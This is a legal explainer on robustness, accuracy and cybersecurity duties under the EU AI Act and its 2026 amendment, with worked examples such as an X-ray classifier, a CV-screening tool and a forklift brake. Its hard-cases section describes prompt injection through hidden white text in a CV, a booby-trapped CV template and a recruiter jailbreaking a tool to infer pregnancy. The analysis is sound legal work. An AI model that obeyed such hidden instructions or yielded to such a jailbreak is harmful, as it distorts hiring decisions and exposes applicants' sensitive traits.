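# Robustness and accuracy duties under the EU AI Act: what applies to which AI systems, and where the text is unclear

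## How the AI Act is built and what robustness means in machine learning

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Like every EU regulation, it applies directly in all member states. It covers the sale and use of AI systems in the EU, and a separate chapter deals with general-purpose models such as large language models. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the member states' governments sit, reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023 and signed the final text on 13 June 2024, according to the chronology at European Sources Online. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The same institutions amended it in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

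The duties on accuracy and robustness are mainly in *Article 15*, reproduced in the European Commission's online AI Act Explorer. High-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk, and Article 15 applies only to the high-risk level.

### General duties in the law, technical detail in standards

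The Act is product-safety law. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, trace its design to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's established way of regulating products. Under that framework, legislation sets out what a product must achieve, and technical standards supply the details. Article 15 therefore contains no minimum accuracy, no list of tests and no limit on how much performance a system may lose when conditions change.

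The most important standards are harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary. Once a standard's reference appears in the Official Journal of the EU, a provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities presume its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

The legal force of a sentence in the AI Act depends on where it appears. The articles are binding, and the annexes add detail to them, such as the list of high-risk uses. The recitals, numbered paragraphs before Article 1, give the legislator's reasons and use "should" where the articles use "shall". They are not strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's Court of Justice has given them great weight in its case law. A court deciding what "robustness" means will probably start with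 the recitals. Commission guidelines are not binding either. The Commission says so in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) and adds that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Providers, deployers, systems and models

Article 3 defines providers and deployers. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts the system into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

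If a company sells software for reading chest X-rays to a hospital, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that builds such software for its own wards and runs it under its own name is both, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. The distinction matters because Article 16(a) requires the provider to make sure that a high-risk system complies with Article 15.

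Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments. It may keep learning after deployment but does not have to. The European Commission breaks this definition into seven elements and treats the capacity to infer as the one that separates AI from ordinary software. Its examples of AI include diagnostic systems that learn from medical images labelled by experts, and early expert systems for diagnosis, which do not learn from data but reason from knowledge supplied by doctors. A chess program that searches through moves with a classical evaluation function and a forecast that only repeats last week's average temperature fall outside the definition.

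The definition's boundary is unclear. The Commission also excludes some systems that use linear or logistic regression because they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this. It discusses these systems as aids to mathematical optimisation, so it is hard to tell whether the same reasoning would exclude a logistic regression that scores loan applicants. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically.

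The Act does not define AI models in general, as JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* also notes. This is awkward because Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as a kind of AI model. The best available guidance is in Recital 97, which describes models as essential components of AI systems that become systems only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. In the X-ray product, the model is the trained network that turns pixel values into a diagnosis. The system also includes the software that fetches and rescales each image, the threshold for raising an alert, and the screen that the radiologist reads.

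Article 15 applies to the whole system, not just to the model inside it. If the rescaling software distorts the images, the high-risk system has failed, even if the network scored well when its developers tested it alone. Machine-learning researchers mostly study models, so their published results seldom show directly whether a system meets Article 15. For large language models, even the boundary between model and system is uncertain. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), terms from early machine learning are hard to apply to such models, while laws like the AI Act assign different obligations to model providers and system providers.

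General-purpose models are the one exception to the Act's focus on systems. They can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build them into many different products. Chapter V of the Act places duties on their providers whether or not the model is part of a high-risk system. The Act has no separate set of rules for a narrow model such as the X-ray network, and regulates it through the system that contains it.

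Nolte and colleagues slightly overstate this when they write that the Act neither regulates nor mentions other models. Under Article 25(4), as amended in 2026, a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

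### One classifier and three kinds of input

The same X-ray classifier can show what machine-learning researchers mean by robustness. To build it, radiologists label several thousand images as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters until its answers largely match the labels. The developers hold back some of the labelled images and use them afterwards as a test. Write f for the classifier, x for an image, y for the correct label and P for the distribution, meaning the whole population of images and labels from which the training and test sets come. The test then estimates this quantity:

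accuracy on P = the probability that f(x) = y when (x, y) comes from P

Suppose the result is 95%. An ordinary image from the same machine and the same sort of patient comes from P, so the figure is a fair guide to how often the classifier will read such images correctly. It is little help in predicting accuracy on images from anywhere else.

Now the hospital replaces its X-ray machine. The new one may store or present images differently, for example with other grey levels, even though the patients and their illnesses are the same. The classifier now receives images from a different distribution, Q, a change called distribution shift, and its accuracy on Q may be well below 95%. Nobody has attacked the system, and the software may run without error messages. A shift can also come from the system's own influence, as when film recommendations change viewers' tastes, which then change the data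 behind later recommendations. Researchers use the term non-adversarial robustness for the ability to maintain performance under such shifts or under random noise in the data.

To create an adversarial example, an attacker starts with an image x that the classifier f reads correctly and looks for an alteration d that makes f(x + d) wrong but is too small for a radiologist to notice. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and it occurs in many types of model and data. The average over a population, which mattered for the new X-ray machine, is of little use here because the attacker searches for an alteration that works and needs only one. A classifier can therefore cope well with a new machine and still fail on alterations that no machine would produce by chance. Adversarial robustness is resistance to this kind of manipulation. In a wider sense, the term also covers defences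 against people who tamper with the training data or try to extract the model.

So researchers use "robustness" for both problems, but the Act uses separate terms. Article 15(4) requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Article 15(5) treats deliberate manipulation by unauthorised third parties as a cybersecurity issue and names adversarial examples. Nolte and colleagues match non-adversarial robustness with the Act's "robustness" and adversarial robustness with its "cybersecurity", though they offer this only as a simple explanatory model.

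The cause of a failure determines which of the two paragraphs applies. The same streaks on an image fall under Article 15(4) if a worn detector caused them and under Article 15(5) if an intruder planted them. Headings in test reports can therefore mislead. A "robustness evaluation" that consists only of adversarial tests is evidence about cybersecurity in the Act's sense, but not about what happens when the hospital changes its equipment.

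### How attacks moved from robustness to cybersecurity

Earlier EU documents followed the broader usage. The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel appointed by the Commission, used robust AI to mean AI that performs "in a safe, secure, and reliable manner". One of the panel's seven requirements was "technical robustness and safety", which included resilience to attack. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence also put attacks under "robustness and accuracy".

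The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act was, according to Nolte and colleagues, the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it assigned resilience against attacks to cybersecurity. The 2024 Act kept that split. Recital 75 links technical robustness to errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations, while Recital 76 places attacks by malicious third parties under cybersecurity.

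The older usage survives in Recital 27, which recalls the 2019 guidelines and their principles and still describes technical robustness as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Nolte and colleagues think this is left over from the drafting process. They are probably right, since the recital summarises principles that were never binding and expressly leaves the Act's binding requirements untouched. It gives little reason to interpret Article 15(4) as covering attacks.

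### When the duties begin to apply

Article 15 does not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, largely because the standards were late. The authoritative text, in the Official Journal, records the European Parliament's position on 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision on 29 June. The amendment is dated 8 July, was published in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), reports final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, mistakenly gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date.

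The main dates are now these:

| Date | What applies from that day |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions and most of the prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter V, on general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements, for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements, for products and safety components under Annex I, such as medical devices |

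Before the amendment, the Annex III date was 2 August 2026 and the Annex I date was 2 August 2027. Older guidance still uses these dates.

Article 111(2) also exempts a high-risk system lawfully marketed before the relevant date from the Act's high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. According to the amendment's recitals, marketing a single unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the X-ray classifier counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, and the company sells the first copy in June 2028, the company could keep selling the same design to private clinics for years without having to meet Article 15.

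## Finding which duties apply to a given system or model

Providers classify their own systems, and national market surveillance authorities can check the result. The classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The same neural network can therefore be high-risk in one product and carry no Article 15 duties in another.

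The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives detailed guidance. The draft is not binding, and parts of it describe the older text because the Commission released it for consultation in May 2026, before the amendment became law. In its briefing *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

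### The questions in order

1. Does the Act cover the software at all? It must be an AI system or a general-purpose model. The Act leaves out systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and those built solely for scientific research. The provider of a general-purpose model turns to Chapter V. If the same company also sells a system built on that model, it answers the remaining questions for the system.
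2. Does Article 5 prohibit the practice? The European Commission counts nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. No amount of accuracy makes them lawful.
3. Is the system a product, or the safety component of a product, under one of the laws in Annex I, and must that product undergo a third-party conformity assessment? Article 6(1) makes the system high-risk only if both things are true. Article 15 then applies if the law is in Section A of the annex, but not directly if it is in Section B.
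4. Does the intended purpose match a use in Annex III? The annex has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses under each heading count. Software that books meeting rooms in a school is not high-risk just because a school uses it.
5. If Annex III covers the use, does Article 6(3) exempt the system?
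6. Does the system generate synthetic audio, images, video or text? If so, Article 50(2) requires the provider to mark the output, whatever the answers on high risk.
7. Who is the provider now, and when did the system first reach the market? Article 25 can turn a customer into a provider, and Article 111 delays or lifts the duties for older systems.

The product question is enough to establish that the X-ray classifier from the previous section is a high-risk system under Section A. Diagnostic software is itself a medical device, and EU medical device law generally requires an outside body to assess it.

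The duties that follow from each class are these:

| Class | Accuracy and robustness | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | None, because nobody may market or use the system | None |
| Annex III uses | Article 15(1) to (4) | Article 15(1) and (5) |
| Annex I, Section A products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Article 15(1) to (4), unless the Commission limits them for products whose own law protects people equally well | Article 15(1) and (5), with the same proviso |
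| Annex I, Section B products, such as cars, aircraft and machinery | None directly; the product's own law applies | None directly; the product's own law applies |
| Annex III uses that Article 6(3) exempts | None, but the provider must document its reasoning and register the system | None |
| Systems that generate synthetic content (Article 50(2)) | None for the content; its markings must be "robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible | No separate duty |
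| All other AI systems | None; voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95) | None; voluntary codes of conduct |
| General-purpose models without systemic risk | No required level; mainly documentation duties | None |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure |

The table covers only the AI Act. Other EU laws, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, may add duties for the same product. The classes can also overlap, so a high-risk system that generates text may have to meet both Article 15 and Article 50(2).

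The proviso for Section A products comes from Article 2(13), which the European Union added in 2026. It requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts (legal acts that supplement or amend a law within limits the law sets) by 2 August 2027. These acts must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, and they can exempt the products they name from parts of Articles 9 to 15. A maker of AI medical devices therefore cannot yet be sure that all of Article 15 will apply to it.

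### Robustness duties outside the high-risk class

One of the prohibitions comes close to a robustness duty. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers apps built for the purpose, but also general image generators if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. According to the recitals of the European Union's amendment, providers must account for users who could foreseeably bypass the safeguards without significant technical changes. The provider of an ordinary image generator therefore needs evidence that its filters withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, even though it has no Article 15 duties.

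Article 50(2) uses "robust" in a different sense, to describe the technique for marking synthetic output. Providers must mark this output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect its origin, and the technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. An image generator can meet this duty even if it draws hands with six fingers, but may fail it if cropping a picture removes the watermark. Feasibility, cost, the type of content and the state of the art all limit the duty, and tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

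It is unclear whether "robust" in Article 50(2) includes resistance to deliberate removal of the mark. Article 15 puts attacks under cybersecurity, but Article 50(2) has no cybersecurity requirement. People who want to deceive others have the strongest reason to remove a mark, so the duty would have little purpose if it ignored them. The Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

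### The seven principles in Recital 27

The Act does not require every AI system to be robust, though Recital 27 can give that impression. The recital recalls the seven principles of the 2019 ethics guidelines. One is technical robustness and safety. The others concern human control over AI, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, the good of society and the environment, and accountability. The recital applies all seven to AI in general, without distinguishing, for example, a spam filter from a surgical robot.

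But it also calls them non-binding. They bind only where an article turns them into a duty, as Article 14 does for human oversight and Article 15 does for robustness. Both articles cover only high-risk systems. Nolte and colleagues likewise say the Act makes some of the principles binding for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The provider of a spam filter does not violate the AI Act if the filter stops working when spammers change their vocabulary.

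Recital 27 recommends the principles as a basis for the voluntary codes of conduct in Article 95, through which providers of such systems can commit to some or all of the high-risk requirements. A market surveillance authority cannot fine a company under Article 15 for breaking such a code, but customers may have a claim under contract or consumer law if the company advertised its commitment.

### When an Annex III system escapes

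Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must show that the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
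- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for example by translating the documents in a file.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. This rules out most recruitment tools that a provider would want to exempt, because scoring applicants means evaluating them.

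A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment before marketing the system, give that documentation to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

The exemption removes all Article 15 duties. Suppose an employer uses a program that only deletes duplicate job applications, and it mistakes two applicants with the same name for one person. One of them could miss out on a job as a result. Yet if the program qualifies as a narrow procedural tool, its provider had no duty under the Act to make it robust. An authority could still dispute the exemption on the ground that the risk of harm was significant, so a provider has good reason to test for such errors before writing the assessment.

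### How a customer becomes the provider

Article 25(1) gives the provider's duties to any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, though a contract may allocate the duties differently;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
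- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a hospital retrains the X-ray classifier on its own images, and the vendor did not plan for this in its assessment, the hospital may itself have to prove that the retrained system is accurate and robust. Under a separate rule for Section A products, a manufacturer that sells a high-risk safety component together with its product, under its own name, counts as the provider even if another firm wrote the software.

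Once someone else becomes the provider of a system, the original provider no longer has that role for that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Under the European Union's amendment, this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. Without this help, a company would struggle to test the robustness of a model it did not train.

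However, the original provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the documentation could therefore mean that the new provider has to meet all the duties without technical help. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Systems already on the market

The grace period in Article 111(2), described in the previous section, lasts until a system's design changes significantly. It does not cover the prohibitions in Article 5, which apply to both old and new systems.

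Article 111 does not define a significant change. Recital 177 equates it in substance with a substantial modification, but this helps only partly, because the definition of that term refers to an initial conformity assessment, which many older systems never had. The recital also mentions changes to the intended purpose, while the article mentions only changes to the design. If a vendor starts to market an unchanged system for a new high-risk use, the recital therefore supports applying the duties, but the article's wording does not. The article should prevail because it is binding and the recital is not, but relying on it would be risky for the vendor, since a court may treat the new use as a new system.

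Other paragraphs set fixed deadlines:

- AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems for borders, visas and police cooperation that are in place before 2 August 2027 must comply by the end of 2030.
- Providers of general-purpose models marketed before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027.
- Generators of synthetic content that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had to meet the marking duty by 2 December 2026.

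### Example: a CV-screening tool built on a language model

A software company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's large language model. The tool reads CVs, scores each applicant and gives recruiters a ranked list. A retailer buys the tool.

The firm that makes the language model is the provider of a general-purpose model and has the duties in Chapter V. The software company is the provider of an AI system. Article 5 does not prohibit the tool unless the company adds something like a video module that infers applicants' emotions. No law in Annex I covers CV software, but point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruitment, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates.

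The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply, because scoring applicants is profiling. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service for the Act, reaches the same result for a very similar system that ranks candidates for employment agencies, reasoning that the recommendations directly affect which candidates the agency refers to employers. The company also cannot easily avoid the rules by selling a CV reader and a ranking module as two products. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), under the Commission's draft guidance, linked components count as one system where their joint output shapes a decision.

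The software company must therefore meet Article 15 for the whole tool, including the component that extracts text from PDF files. The retailer is a deployer but would become a provider if it put its own brand on the tool.

The answer is less certain if the retailer subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot instead of using the specialist tool, and writes a standing prompt that scores CVs. It then depends on how the chatbot's vendor describes the product. Under the European Commission's draft, a vendor that presents a system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, has given it a high-risk intended purpose. The vendor is then the provider of a high-risk system, and the retailer is a deployer. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's advertising shows recruiters ranking candidates.

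If the vendor clearly and consistently excludes recruitment, the retailer has probably changed the intended purpose, and Article 25 makes it the provider. It would then owe all the Article 15 duties for a system it cannot inspect, with no right to the vendor's help. One could also argue that using a product against its instructions is misuse and does not change its purpose. But then nobody would be responsible for the accuracy of the scores, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of Article 25. Until the guidelines on Article 25 appear, an employer would be wise to avoid this arrangement or prepare for a provider's duties.

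If the software company first sells the CV tool in early 2027, the grace period in Article 111(2) covers later sales to private employers. Replacing the underlying language model with a newer one would probably end the grace period, because that changes the component that produces the scores. Vendors replace such models often, so it may be short.

### What counts as a safety component

For products, classification usually depends on whether the AI is a safety component. Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it either fulfils a safety function or its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

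The EU legislators thought the original definition was too vague and feared that it would make too many systems high-risk. In 2026 they specified that a component has a safety function only where its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety".

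Under the second test, software can still be a safety component because of what happens when it fails, whatever purpose the provider states. The European Commission's draft gives examples. Software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. A program that only adjusts heating schedules is not, because its failure leads to discomfort or a higher bill rather than danger. Software that controls how a lift's doors close is a safety component even if the provider's only aim was efficient operation.

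The amended wording is unclear about AI systems whose failure could damage property without hurting anyone. The definition in Article 3(14) covers harm to persons and property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. For example, an AI system that optimises a machine's speed might wreck the machine if it failed, but injure no one. The definition seems to include this system, but Article 6(1a) may exclude it as mere performance optimisation, and Article 6(1b) does not clearly bring it back in. One possible reading is that a function whose failure destroys property is not a "non-safety" aspect at all, but the text does not settle this.

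Being a safety component makes an AI system high-risk only if the product is also required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The European Commission still treats AI in such products as high-risk, arguing that a manufacturer's choice of procedure cannot change the risk class. This reading stretches the word "required", but the amended Article 43(3) supports it by setting conditions for using this self-assessment route with high-risk AI. Under the new Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment no longer counts if the law requires it solely for risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference that affects neither.

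### The dispute over machinery

The 2026 amendment moved the Machinery Regulation, which covers equipment from power saws to industrial robots, from Section A of Annex I to Section B. As a result, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

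The case for the change is that manufacturers would otherwise have to follow two overlapping laws for one machine. The European Parliament presented it as ending overlapping rules on machinery safety, and the amendment's recitals also cite the sector's specific needs. Some critics want much larger changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment's changes are more cosmetic than real.

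The European Trade Union Confederation objects from the opposite side. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out its view that the change is unnecessary because the Act already had mechanisms to prevent duplicated paperwork. This view is supported by the amendment's recitals, which list three provisions that let manufacturers include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. Ståhl and Romani also warn that nobody knows how completely the Commission will carry over the safeguards, and that workers will face uncertainty until 2028.

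The limbo has a limited effect because Article 15 had not begun to apply to machinery and, under the postponed timetable, would not have done so before 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explainer from a French body concerned with occupational risks, points out that the essential health and safety requirements for machinery remain fully applicable in the meantime. Ståhl and Romani slightly overstate the gap when they write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Its Annex III already has rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", including a duty to make it possible to record data on their safety-related decisions.

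Their concern about the transfer itself is harder to answer. If machinery had stayed in Section A, Article 15 would have applied automatically in August 2028. Now its protection depends on the Commission finishing the delegated acts in time, and on neither the Parliament nor the Council objecting to them. The amendment does limit the Commission's discretion somewhat, by requiring a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. For other products in Section B, such as aircraft, the Commission only has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain rules.

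Until standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create a protection that the legislation lacks. They are right, because the Machinery Regulation will not contain the requirements for high-risk AI until the delegated acts add them.

### Example: a forklift's AI emergency brake

Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI is meant to detect an imminent collision and apply the brakes. When a colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise the person, and the driver has to brake manually.

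The brake is a safety component under both tests, because its purpose is to prevent injury and people may be hurt if it fails. The European Commission's draft gives the similar example of a vision system that stops a robot when it detects a person nearby. Ståhl and Romani fear that any further narrowing of "safety component" could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk class, but the wording adopted in 2026 does not do that.

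Whether the brake is high-risk depends on whether it needs a third-party assessment, and the Machinery Regulation is unclear on this. It requires one for safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A brake that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly fits, but many networks learn only at the factory and their parameters stay fixed afterwards. If the phrase excludes these networks, a manufacturer could argue that its brake is not high-risk. The delegated acts would then not cover the brake either, because they apply only to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). This ambiguity may matter more for the safety of warehouse workers than the new definition of "safety component".

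If the brake is high-risk, Article 15 still does not apply directly. A manufacturer that sells the forklift in 2027 must meet the machinery rules on safe and reliable control systems. From August 2028 it should also have to meet the new AI requirements. The delegated acts will determine whether those requirements exempt forklift models already on sale, as Article 111(2) does for other high-risk systems.

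If the manufacturer adds a feature that uses the same cameras to score drivers on how carefully they work, that feature would have to meet Article 15 from December 2027, because point 4(b) of Annex III covers monitoring and evaluating workers. The brake in the same vehicle would remain under machinery law.

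## Reading Article 15: what robustness covers and how much is required

A provider whose system is covered by Article 15 has to work out what the article requires. The main difficulties are deciding which failures count as a lack of robustness and how much robustness is enough.

### The five paragraphs

Under the general duty in paragraph 1, systems must have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act does not define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity.

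Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, so a provider cannot breach it. A provider also cannot wait for the benchmarks before complying with its own duties, because those duties do not depend on them.

Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. This paragraph does not mention robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to cover it too.

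Paragraph 4 covers robustness. In the text the European Commission publishes online, systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, especially those arising from contact with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. It may use redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan, but does not have to.

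Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A CV-screening tool that retrains itself on the candidates recruiters invited would create such a feedback loop, since recruiters mostly invite people the tool has ranked highly.

Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. Systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, deal with attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data.

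### Accidents and attacks

According to Nolte and colleagues, robustness is a new term in EU legislation. They base their distinction between accidents and attacks on the wording of paragraphs 4 and 5. Both paragraphs protect a system's consistent performance, but paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, which happen unintentionally, while the word "attempt" in paragraph 5 implies that someone is deliberately trying to alter the system's outputs.

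The 2026 amendment gives this reading some extra support. Its Recital 37 lists the risks that the high-risk requirements address, and names "poor robustness or accuracy" separately from "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties". However, the recital mainly concerns the compliance burden on makers of regulated products, so the legislators may not have chosen every word carefully.

The match with non-adversarial and adversarial robustness in machine learning is rougher, because both legal terms are broader than the technical ones. Paragraph 4 also covers a server that runs out of memory, which few machine-learning researchers would call a robustness problem. Nolte and colleagues include theft of a model's parameters under cybersecurity, along with denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable, for example by flooding it with requests.

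Distribution shift fits paragraph 4 less clearly than the mapping suggests. When a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, the new machine and the classifier's software both work as intended. A provider could argue that this involves no error or fault, and that "inconsistencies" means contradictory data rather than unfamiliar data.

Recital 75 weakens that argument by adding "unexpected situations" to the list and recommending mechanisms that safely interrupt a system operating outside predetermined boundaries. Images from an unfamiliar machine are a good example of both. Even if a court disagreed, paragraph 1 would still require appropriate accuracy throughout the lifecycle, and a classifier that misreads the new images does not have it. The provider would at most face a milder standard, "appropriate" instead of "as resilient as possible".

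### Hard cases

**A user causes a failure by accident.** An applicant submits a CV laid out in two columns. The screening tool reads straight across both, jumbles the dates and records that the applicant has never held a job for more than a month. Paragraph 4 plainly covers this, since it mentions interaction with natural persons.

If the applicant instead adds invisible white text telling the language model to award full marks, paragraph 5 applies, because the applicant had permission to submit a CV but not to instruct the model. The case is harder if the applicant downloaded a CV template without knowing that its designer had hidden the instruction in it. Paragraph 5 still seems the better fit, because the designer planned the manipulation and the paragraph does not require attackers to deliver the input themselves.

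Some applicants repeat every phrase from the job advertisement to raise their scores. It would be strange to call them attackers, since people have always written CVs to please the reader. If repeating the phrases works well, the tool is measuring vocabulary rather than suitability, which looks more like poor accuracy under paragraph 1 than a security vulnerability.

**An authorised user jailbreaks the system.** A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to ignore its safety constraints. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity, because they exploit vulnerabilities and enable misuse. But suppose a recruiter persuades the CV tool to guess which applicants are pregnant, which its safeguards should prevent. The employer authorised the recruiter to use the tool, and it is odd to call the employer's own staff a third party.

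On a narrow reading, then, paragraph 5 does not cover the jailbreak. Paragraph 4 hardly fits either, because the recruiter acted deliberately.

On a broader reading, authorisation depends on what a person does rather than which account they use, so the recruiter may rank candidates but may not switch off safeguards. Computer security likewise treats an employee who uses a valid password to copy confidential files as a threat. The broader reading also suits the article's purpose better, because applicants suffer the same harm whoever types the prompt. However, it stretches the words "third parties", and a provider facing a fine could reasonably argue against it.

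The gap matters less because Article 9(2) requires providers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and attempts to jailbreak a language model are highly foreseeable.

**Someone exploits an existing fault.** Suppose the CV tool's PDF reader drops any page that uses a certain rare font. At first this affects one CV in 10,000, by chance, and is a small paragraph 4 problem. Then somebody describes the fault on a forum, and applicants start using the font to hide pages. Paragraph 5 now applies as well.

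One repair would satisfy both paragraphs, but the risk is now greater because an attacker can trigger the fault deliberately instead of waiting for the one case in 10,000. A provider that tolerated the fault because it was rare has to reconsider, and would have done better to ask from the start whether anyone could do this.

Paragraph 5 points the same way by including "model flaws" among the AI-specific problems that technical solutions must address. Nolte and colleagues find the term vague, and note that it has no established counterpart in machine learning. They propose to limit it to flaws that let someone exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities. On that view, a flaw in the model can matter for cybersecurity before anyone has used it, and many serious faults would come under both paragraphs. (The PDF reader is not a model, so the general rule on "system vulnerabilities" would cover it instead.)

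The choice of paragraph matters in practice because only paragraph 4 contains the phrase "as resilient as possible" and expressly requires organisational measures. The Commission also asked the standards bodies for separate specifications on robustness and cybersecurity. When it is unclear which paragraph applies, the safest course is to test and document the problem under both.

### Texts that blur the line

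Recital 27 includes resistance to deliberate manipulation in "technical robustness". If Article 15(4) had that meaning, providers would also have to make their systems as resilient as possible against attacks, and the separate standard in Article 15(5) would have no purpose. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a law redundant. This is a stronger reason to set Recital 27 aside than the recital's origin in the 2019 ethics guidelines.

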